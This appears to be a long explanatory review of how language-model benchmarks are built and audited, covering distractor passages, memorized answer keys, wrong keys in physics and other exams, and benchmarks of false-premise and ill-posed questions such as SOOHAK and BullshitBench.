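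The passage made models that reason by default answer a little less consistently over the five attempts, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

#### Difficulty ratings

In separate calls, Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier than the clean ones, although they got the versions with the passage wrong more often. The paper's title rests partly on this weak result. The difference is tiny on a ten-point scale and falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.071). A difficulty rating also isn't the same as confidence in a particular answer. The ratings do show that the models didn't treat the passage as an obstacle, or they would have rated those versions as harder.

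The passage also lowered accuracy more on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases rated easiest and 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that the model never solves. Such cases made up 14.2% of the easiest quarter and 42.3% of the hardest. When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rating and drop in accuracy became weaker and was only marginally significant.

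#### Distraction or recall

The experiment can't separate recall from reasoning, although Akimitsu presents it as a way to do so. The problems are private, so the models almost certainly hadn't memorized the answers, and anything a model did remember about a problem would help it equally with both versions. Akimitsu treats this second point as a strength because it means that contamination can't explain the models' 12.3-point drop, but it also means that the drop doesn't measure contamination.

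It measures distraction, which is still a weakness in reasoning. It is hard to say how serious the weakness is without knowing how economics students would do on the same 60 pairs. People get distracted too, and in an exam where every other detail matters, they can reasonably assume that a relevant-looking passage does too. Some of the passages may make a problem ambiguous. A few economists could settle this fairly easily by solving the altered versions without seeing the answer key.

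### Changed requirements in coding tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a set of 89 modified coding tasks, in October 2026. The originals come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, those tasks were written from scratch and never added to the projects, so they could not have entered training data through the projects' code. Lo and Lo changed either the requirements or the starting code of each task, and updated the reference solution and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the modified tasks than on the originals.

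*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicates the comparison with two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops of 15.8 and 13.3 points are too large to be chance, given four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one.

The models may have learned solutions to the familiar tasks and keep using them when the instructions change. This is plausible for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept applying remembered rules in Terminal-Bench after the task files had changed to contradict them. But the replication does not control for added difficulty. An agent that has to complete the original task and also follow an unusual rule about filenames has one more way to fail. An agent that has never seen DeepSWE might overlook the rule just as often, because most programmers name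 files by habit, including whether to use lowercase.

The two models, which come from different developers, may have dropped by similar amounts because both trained on DeepSWE or close imitations of it, or because the modified tasks are about 15 points harder for any model. Results on Lo and Lo's tasks from a capable model finished before DeepSWE came out would make it much easier to tell which explanation is right. If that model lost only two or three points, added difficulty could not explain the rest of the other models' drops.

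### Problems written from scratch

The surest way to rule out a remembered answer is to write a new problem, but it has to be about as hard as the old ones. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, January 2026) tries this with a standard exercise from the theory of computation, designing a deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it moves to one of a fixed number of states, and at the end it accepts or rejects the string. A typical exercise asks for a machine that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is an a.

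One study used 90 exercises whose solutions are available online and 180 new ones. The researchers wrote 60 of the new exercises by combining several constraints by hand. For the other 120, they generated a random machine for each, derived a formula for the strings it accepts, and gave the models the formula. A program compared each model's machine with the correct one on every string of up to six symbols and on 2,000 longer strings. People then checked each model's machine.

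| Model | Known exercises | New exercises, direct answer | New exercises, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.67% | 24.10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.12% | Often timed out |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.33% | 54.00% |

All three models also answered all 50 factual questions about such machines correctly. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on these tasks mainly reflects memorization. The drops of 30 to 64 points are poor evidence for that conclusion because the new exercises are also much harder.

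In the researchers' own example, all three models solved the exercise about the third-to-last symbol but failed a new one, in which the fourth-to-last symbol must be an a and "bb" must never come before an a. The researchers say the two require similar reasoning. But the smallest correct machine has 8 states for the first exercise and 17 for the second, counting the state for strings that can no longer qualify. On the researchers' scale, the first exercise is medium and the second is hard, which starts at 13 states. Of all the new exercises, 41% are hard.

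The last column of the table is further evidence that memory alone doesn't explain the scores. In that condition, the prompt led the models through four textbook methods of construction, and Gemini's score on the new exercises rose by almost 25 points. Those exercises had just been invented, so the longer prompt can't have helped Gemini remember them. Gemini evidently had some ability that the direct format, with no intermediate reasoning, didn't bring out. Simply telling the models to think step by step lowered all three scores, so more reasoning text doesn't automatically help.

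The counts behind the percentages for direct answers are unclear, because none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of exercises out of 90 or 180. Comparing old and new exercises with the same number of states would be a far better test, and the new ones already have difficulty labels.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used new problems to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns from their training text. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without example sentences. The rules combined rare or unknown features, so following familiar word patterns often produced the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

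Performance varied a lot, and for some rules the evidence is a shift in the right direction rather than a correct answer. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof and don't claim that the models reason as people do. An existence proof is enough to counter the strong form of the parrot claim, which is that such behavior can't occur at all.

### Open problems in mathematics

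Unsolved problems provide much stronger evidence against pure recall, because there is no known answer for the model to remember. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he also released a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines in Lean.

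It was one of many such results. djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A single famous proof might owe a great deal to the mathematician involved, but it is harder to explain dozens of results that way.

According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI put about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them on October 6, 2026. It counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI didn't need a huge search for each one.

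Trial and error might explain how the model found counterexamples, but these make up only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, and most of the results are general proofs. A single number for which a claim fails is enough to disprove a claim about all whole numbers, and a long search might find such a number without much of an argument.

Another objection is that an obscure "open" problem may already have been solved in a forgotten paper, and a model that has read the paper could reproduce the answer. That may explain a few of the less prominent results, but it can't explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because mathematicians had watched that problem closely for more than a century.

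Memory still plays a part in these proofs. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the October release. In it, Roman Sauer writes that two of OpenAI's solutions use a technique of his, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The model had presumably learned the technique from papers like these, but it applied it to two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. He points out that mathematicians also work by applying a few tricks again and again. Recalling a method and adapting it to a new problem counts as reasoning under the definition used here, because the steps still work when the details change.

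The results on open problems and on altered versions are compatible. Most of the measured drops come from older or smaller models than the ones behind these proofs, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were already a generation or more behind by late 2026. The tasks also differ. A researcher who poses an open problem states it precisely and leaves out irrelevant paragraphs, and a system can fail many times before it finds a proof. Akimitsu's models had one attempt at a time at a problem that contained a misleading passage. A model could do well on open problems and still be easily distracted by such a passage.

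## When the answer key is wrong

Comparing scores on original and altered questions only works if the stored answers to both are right. In many benchmarks, some aren't. The key may be wrong, the question may leave out a necessary condition or allow two answers, or the marking program may reject a correct answer because of its format. When the key is wrong, a model that reproduces the error scores higher on that item than one that notices the problem and answers correctly.

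### A perfect reasoner in second place

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model that reasons perfectly scores 90, while one that has memorized the key scores 100.

A model doesn't have to remember the whole key to come out ahead. As in the formula for altered versions, let r be the share of answers it remembers and s the share of items it can work out, and let e be the share of wrong keys. If the remembered items are a fair sample, and no other answer matches a wrong key by luck, then

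score = r + (1 − r)(1 − e)s.

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that can solve 80% of the items and has memorized 70% of the key scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 92%. It ranks above a model that solves every item correctly but has memorized none of the key, which scores 90%.

A model can also reproduce an answer key's error without having seen the test, because models and the people who write keys learn from many of the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers changed after official corrections to published texts. Five models answered the questions without access to documents. Of their 295 answers, 127 gave either the corrected or the uncorrected version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the uncorrected one. For example, all five models said that a certain test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory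 under EU rules, but the corrected regulation makes it mandatory. A benchmark writer who relied on the uncorrected text would have marked all five answers correct.

### Re-grading physics

Physicists who use AI models in their work often find them strong, yet the models have scored low on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and sort the cases into three classes. In a benchmark error, the question or the stored answer is defective. In a grader error, both are sound and the model is right, but the marking program rejects its answer. In a model error, the model itself is at fault.

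For four of the benchmarks, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and collected the questions on which the benchmark marked every attempt wrong. Physics PhD students then reviewed those questions. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level problems from many fields), specialists reviewed every selected question, regardless of the model's answers, and fixed the faulty ones where they could.

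One item from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The key gives −√2, but the right answer is 2 − √2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative, so a reader could reject the key's answer without solving the problem. An item from PRISM-Physics asks which of three times an electron took to reach a detector, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to determine the answer, and it lost the mark because the key lists 33 nanoseconds. Some tests include ill-posed questions on purpose and reward that reply, but this question was ill-posed by accident.

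The grading program's errors are simpler. In a problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program gave the model no credit.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
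| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Of the 308 cases, 194 (63%) were benchmark errors, 95 (31%) were grader errors and 19 (6%) were model errors. The 63% is a share of the audited error cases, not of all physics questions. It also mixes two kinds of audit, because the CMT-Benchmark and CritPt counts include faulty questions on which the model's answer may have matched the key. Among the 250 rejected questions from the other four benchmarks, 57% were benchmark errors, 38% were grader errors and 5% were model errors.

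#### How far to trust the corrected scores

The reviewers of those 250 questions could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have biased them towards the model. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions, and they disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake at all. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

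A larger problem is that on these four benchmarks the team looked for defects only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. If the model's answer matched a wrong key, the question stayed in and still counts as correct. On HLE-Physics, the team removed 86 of 202 questions. The model originally scored 47.3%, or about 95 right answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. Removing failed questions is therefore enough to explain the whole rise to 78.7%. That doesn't make the rise spurious, since defective questions should be removed, but auditing the passed questions too would probably have lowered the corrected score a little.

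CMT-Benchmark avoids this problem and gives the cleanest result. The specialists checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. They kept the same marking procedure, and the score still rose by 26 points.

The rise on CritPt is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The official solutions are secret, so each reviewer derived a new one and could use AI tools. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these new solutions on the 56 reviewed problems, before anyone had repaired a question. Its official score is 32.3% on all 70 problems. The 14 problems that the team didn't review can't explain the gap, because the model would still have scored 66% if it had failed all of them. Either the official marking rejects many correct answers, or some of the new solutions contain the same mistakes as the model's answers. A separate audit by Anthropic supports the first explanation. According to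 Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

When a model still fails after the answer key is corrected, it has often failed to check its work. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the center of mass to the fragments' landing points. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule doesn't apply without a further assumption.

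### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Chemists and biologists had found similar problems in HLE a year earlier. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which made the exam, later ran their own check and put the figure at about 18%.

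FutureHouse looked for published evidence that contradicted the stored answer, while the makers asked experts whether they disagreed with it. A literature search can turn up a contradicting paper that a specialist would dismiss as outdated or irrelevant, or an obscure result that the specialist has never heard of. One disputed item concerns what snakeflies, a group of insects, eat, and some of its options are New Zealand species. One reader ruled these out on the grounds that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. Another cited an encyclopedia of insects, according to which snakeflies were introduced there around 1900 but never became established. Whether such an item counts as wrong depends on how the reviewer treats conflicting sources, so a gap between 18% and 30% isn't surprising, though even 18% means that nearly one answer in five is in doubt.

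#### Why hard benchmarks collect bad items

The way the makers selected questions probably made this worse. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that they kept a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and models answer 85% of the rest correctly. All the wrong-key questions pass the filter, but only 15% of the others do, which is about 14% of all submissions. Wrong-key questions then make up 5 in every 19 surviving questions, or 26%. This share rises as the models used as a filter improve.

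Researchers have repeatedly found that faulty or disputed answer keys are more common among questions that every model fails. In a set of questions about pictures, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of ten human annotators gave it. By this measure, 13% of all the questions had disputed answers, compared with 53% of those that all models failed. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 keys for their medical exam questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection. The objection held for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and for none of 60 questions that all twelve had solved. Of the 125 questions with confirmed objections, only 22 had a wrong key, while most of the others were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good. Because Claude is also a language model,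 it could easily have missed an error that it shared with the twelve.

#### What HLE-Diamond changed

The makers produced HLE-Diamond by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities. It has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include images. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on this set are not comparable with its older HLE scores, which cover 2,158 text-only questions. A higher score on HLE-Diamond could therefore reflect better answer keys, a different mix of questions or a better model.

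HLE-Diamond also introduces a score limit for models that can't read images. Artificial Analysis grades them on all 1,000 questions but gives them only the text of the 272 image questions, so they can't score above about 73% unless they guess what the pictures show.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Answer keys need checking even when experts write them in their own specialty. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected from theoretical physicists. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are hard-to-guess numbers, and a program marks them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49.

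Astra's score looked lower at first because the organizers had marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the physicists' original solutions. In every one of these cases, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

Astra solved the problems without seeing the experts' solutions, and people found the errors when they investigated why the answers differed, so the model can hardly be credited with detecting them. Its record on judging the questions themselves is mixed. Without web search, it failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two of those as unsolvable.

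The one problem that Astra failed in both conditions asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution plays on the terms of the question, but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work with imprecise data. The missing 2% is therefore doubtful evidence of a weakness in physics.

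### Finding suspect items

Having experts re-solve thousands of questions is too expensive, so researchers look for ways to decide which ones to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use only the pattern of right and wrong marks. They assume that a model's average score sums up its ability, as leaderboards do. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The probability that model i answers item j correctly is

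P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the item's difficulty. If this holds, stronger models are more likely to succeed on every item, so success on any item should go along with success on the others.

A wrong answer key can make weak models do better on an item than strong ones. Suppose four models score 95, 90, 60 and 40 on a whole test. On an item with a wrong key, the two best models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while the weakest makes the same mistake as the key and is marked right. Success on this item is now associated with a low total score, so the item needs checking.

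Truong and colleagues compute three such signals for each item. The first is the item's average correlation with the other items, using a version of correlation made for right-or-wrong marks. The second adds up how strongly the item varies together with all the others, relative to chance. The third is the item's correlation with the total score. A negative value on any of them makes the item suspect.

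The researchers tested the signals on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Human reviewers had found 88 of these questions invalid. The signals found invalid questions faster than older methods based on how much models disagree, but each signal missed some that the others caught. The researchers then applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed.

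The method can't detect a wrong key that no model matches, which is where it would be most useful, because when every model fails an item there is no variation to correlate with anything. Memorization could also hide errors. If the highest-scoring models owe their rank partly to remembered keys, they will also give the wrong answers that the key marks as correct, and the pattern will look normal.

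Many of the faults are in the marking. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a marking program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions on one leaderboard were faulty, and 28 of those had marking problems. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after reviewers corrected the benchmark.

#### Agreement against the key

Another method is to look for questions on which many models agree with each other but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this method by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. One question was about the effect of importing an entertainment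 system from China. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

The hit rate is high, but the method missed 51 of 85 wrong keys that reviewers already knew about. In those cases, at least one model matched the wrong key or the models disagreed. Agreement among twelve models is also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance.

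#### Badly written multiple-choice questions

A question can have a correct key and still be a poor test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The judges looked for questions that exist online, questions that a model can answer from the options alone, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions seemed to break at least two rules.

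Many of the rules are about style, such as putting numerical options in order, so breaking one doesn't mean the answer key is wrong. The judges also agreed only moderately with human reviewers. But ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules, compared with 83% on the rest. When Balepur and colleagues dropped the flawed questions, some models moved by up to two places in the ranking, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from third to first.

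Repairs to a benchmark can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, includes extra wrong options written by a language model. In one question, the right answer is that an element's atomic number changes by zero, but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change". By the judges' count, 10% of MMLU questions had more than one right answer, compared with 22% in MMLU-Pro. Models score lower on MMLU-Pro, as intended, but partly because it marks some right answers as wrong.

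### What a ceiling below 100% means

If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 1 − e. That ceiling would be 82% if 18% of all HLE keys were wrong, and 70% if 30% were wrong. The top model on the exam's leaderboard scores 54.8%, so wrong keys could explain only 18 or 30 of the 45 points it is missing. Anthropic reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is above the lower ceiling. The most likely reason is that FutureHouse's estimate, which covers only chemistry and biology, is too high for the exam as a whole. Otherwise, the model must have matched some of the wrong keys.

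A model that scores near the ceiling set by wrong answer keys might still make mistakes on a clean test. GPT-5.6-Sol still missed about a fifth of HLE-Physics after the re-grading, and some of those misses were clearly the model's own mistakes. Wrong keys sometimes have little effect on rankings. When Nananukul and Kejriwal dropped their 125 disputed medical questions, every model gained two to three points, and the only change in order was between two models that had been tied. Rankings are less reliable on a nearly solved test like GSM8K, where faulty questions can account for most of the few points separating the models. Wrong keys also distort measures of confidence, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident.

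A score clearly above the ceiling is a warning sign. A model can match a few wrong keys by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, but one that matches many has probably memorized the key or learned the same errors from the same sources.

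## Questions with false premises or no answer

The electron problem in PRISM-Physics was unanswerable by accident, and GPT-5.6-Sol lost a mark for saying so. Other researchers collect flawed questions on purpose and give a model the mark only if it objects. Some of these questions contain a false premise. Others are ill-posed, meaning their conditions contradict each other or leave out something essential.

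The source of the questions affects how easily a model can spot the flaw and how sure anyone can be that a flaw exists.

### Questions from a forum, from researchers and from Wikipedia

CREPE (Yu et al., 2023) uses real questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them contain a false premise, which linguists call a false presupposition. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) points out that the sound and flawed questions come from the same forum and from neighboring periods, so topic and style are weak clues to which questions are flawed. The drawback is that annotators have to decide what the asker took for granted. Someone who asks about stored current may just mean stored energy.

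FalseQA, also from 2023, consists of simple questions written around an obvious falsehood, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Early language models often tried to answer them. By June 2025, recent models handled them easily, according to *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025). Even invented questions can have debatable flaws. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses the question of why CO₂ is composed of oxygen as an example of a false premise. Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so a model that explains the molecule hasn't obviously made a mistake.

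In MultiHoax, a model has to take several steps to find the flaw. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. Nemati first carried it in 2016, and no Iranian won that event that year. The options are three real Iranian wrestlers and "I do not know", which counts as correct.

To build the set, the researchers used ChatGPT-4o to find 15 Wikipedia pages for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku extracted facts from the pages and drafted questions. A human expert then checked the drafts, reworked some and kept ten per combination, for a total of 700 questions. The researchers tested six models, and all did poorly.

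The multiple-choice format is a weak measure of error detection because a model can get a perfect score by choosing "I do not know" every time. A model with no information about Nemati can be marked correct without detecting the error. The format also has no option for reporting the error if a model does find it.

### Patients' questions

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with real questions from cancer patients. Three cancer specialists rated answers from language models, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5. The answers were mostly accurate but often left false beliefs in the questions uncorrected.

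The researchers then put together 585 questions with false premises and had experts verify them. They designed the questions to trip models up, so the scores don't show how often real patients get misleading answers.

The first version of *Cancer-Myth*, from April 2025, tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 30% of the false premises. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues presented the paper at a machine learning conference in 2026, they reported results for newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43%. That is a real improvement over about one generation of models, but even the newer models date from 2025.

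### Mathematics without an answer

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of new mathematics problems collected for a South Korean government project. The main part has 340 graduate-level and research-related problems, and a separate part, called Refusal, has 99 ill-posed ones. The organizers took the ill-posed problems from submissions they had rejected during quality control because the conditions contradicted each other, an assumption was missing or there was more than one answer. The people who wrote these problems thought they were sound, so the flaws probably resemble those in real mathematical work better than flaws planted on purpose do.

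A reply gets credit if it says the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a reason. A specific answer gets no credit, and neither does a refusal that ignores the mathematics. Eleven models, all from 2025 or early 2026, each attempted every question three times.

| Model | Average over three attempts | Right at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% |
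| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% |

Son and colleagues stress that no model exceeded 50%. This is true of the averages, but Z.ai's GLM-5 objected properly at least once on 73 of the 99 questions, so its problem seems to be partly inconsistency. The models also rank differently than on the main part, where Gemini 3 Pro came first.

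Extra computing helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solve problems but did not help it reject ill-posed ones. At medium reasoning effort, it solved 18.5% of the main problems at least once in three attempts. With more effort and a longer output limit, it solved 29.7%. Its score on the ill-posed problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of five questions.

These scores have no human baseline. Five teams of mathematicians and students took a sample of Soohak, but the sample contained no Refusal questions. Some of the flaws may be subtle enough that most mathematicians would miss them too, as the original writers did.

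### BullshitBench

BullshitBench tests whether models object to questions that use real technical terms but make no sense as a whole. Its creator, Peter Gostev, works at Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. His documentation, *BullshitBench v2*, published under the user name petergpt, describes 100 questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible-sounding framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

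In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) gives the example of a question about why some teams release software more often than others. It asks how much of the variation comes from indentation style and how much from the length of variable names, after controlling for the age of the code and the size of its files. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody can meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model also objected, but then called both factors strong proxies for a team's engineering culture.

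The example is less clear-cut than Gostev suggests. A statistician with data on enough projects could run this regression, and would probably find that neither variable matters much after controlling for programming language. A reply along those lines would be better than either of the two he quotes.

Three model judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response, and the benchmark averages their points.

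| Grade | Points | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pushback (green) | 2 | Clearly rejects the broken premise |
| Partial challenge (amber) | 1 | Points out problems but still works with the premise |
| Accepted nonsense (red) | 0 | Treats the question as valid |

Arena puts the judges' agreement at roughly 80% and reports results for 88 configurations, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of responses with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. These were the best results for six developers in early 2026:

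| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

With 100 questions, a score of 48% has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance. The exact ranks are less certain. Arena says Claude models hold the top eleven places, the lowest with a score of 74%, which can't be right if Qwen 3.5 scored 78%.

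Newer models don't always do better. Google's score rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, petergpt added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to the benchmark's public viewer. Of its responses, 34 were graded as clear pushback, 39 as partial challenge and 27 as accepted nonsense. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

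A high score here doesn't carry over to ill-posed mathematics. Arena reports Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as 74% in one place and 79% in another, but the same model averaged 27.6% on Soohak's Refusal questions. A model can apparently readily reject invented jargon and still miss a contradiction that takes some mathematics to find.

#### Noticing and declining

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an individual's critique of the benchmark, uses the benchmark's public data, which covers 8,000 responses from 80 configurations in early 2026. Its main complaint is that the grades don't separate whether a model notices the nonsense from whether it then declines to go along with it. Under their instructions, judges give zero points to a response that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers.

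One question used the invented legal term "fiduciary intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash's response warned that this is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response zero. It might have satisfied someone who had coined the term and wanted help with it, but a user who believed the term was established law could easily have overlooked the warning.

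To estimate how common such cases are, Ashita Orbis searched the responses with the lowest grade for phrases like "not a real concept". About 6% of them (194 of 3,242) contained one. No person marked these responses, and the critique elsewhere gives 4.5% for what seem to be the same phrases. The search matched only a third of the responses graded as clear pushback, although all of those had presumably objected in some way, so the true share of failed responses in which the model noticed something could be well above 6%.

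Even so, the complaint hardly affects the ranking. Ashita Orbis recalculated the scores, giving each of the 194 responses one point instead of zero. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average rose from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. DeepSeek's rose more, but only by 0.055.

Gostev doesn't respond directly to the critique in his talk, but he explains the design. He argues that a model hasn't rejected the premise if it begins with a caveat and then spends the rest of its answer going along with the question. Ashita Orbis grants that this is defensible for safety, because a warning that the user overlooks does little good. The labels are harder to defend, because the grades describe behavior, such as "clear pushback", while the charts call the result a "detection rate".

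The same ambiguity affects the benchmark's finding that longer reasoning often lowers the score. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models at two reasoning settings. More reasoning helped eight, hurt eleven and made little difference to six. Scores tended to fall where reasoning made the responses longer, and the critique attributes this to the grading, which depends on whether the answer outweighs the objection. But a model that has accepted the premise also has more to write about, so the failure may cause the longer responses rather than result from them.

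#### The judges

One of the three judges is a Claude model, and Claude models lead the ranking, but the data don't show that this judge favored them. It gave Anthropic's models 0.045 points less on average than the other two judges did. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.261 points more than the others did. Because each judge counts for a third, the GPT judge's higher scores add only about 0.09 to OpenAI's average, far less than the gap of almost 0.6 between the two companies.

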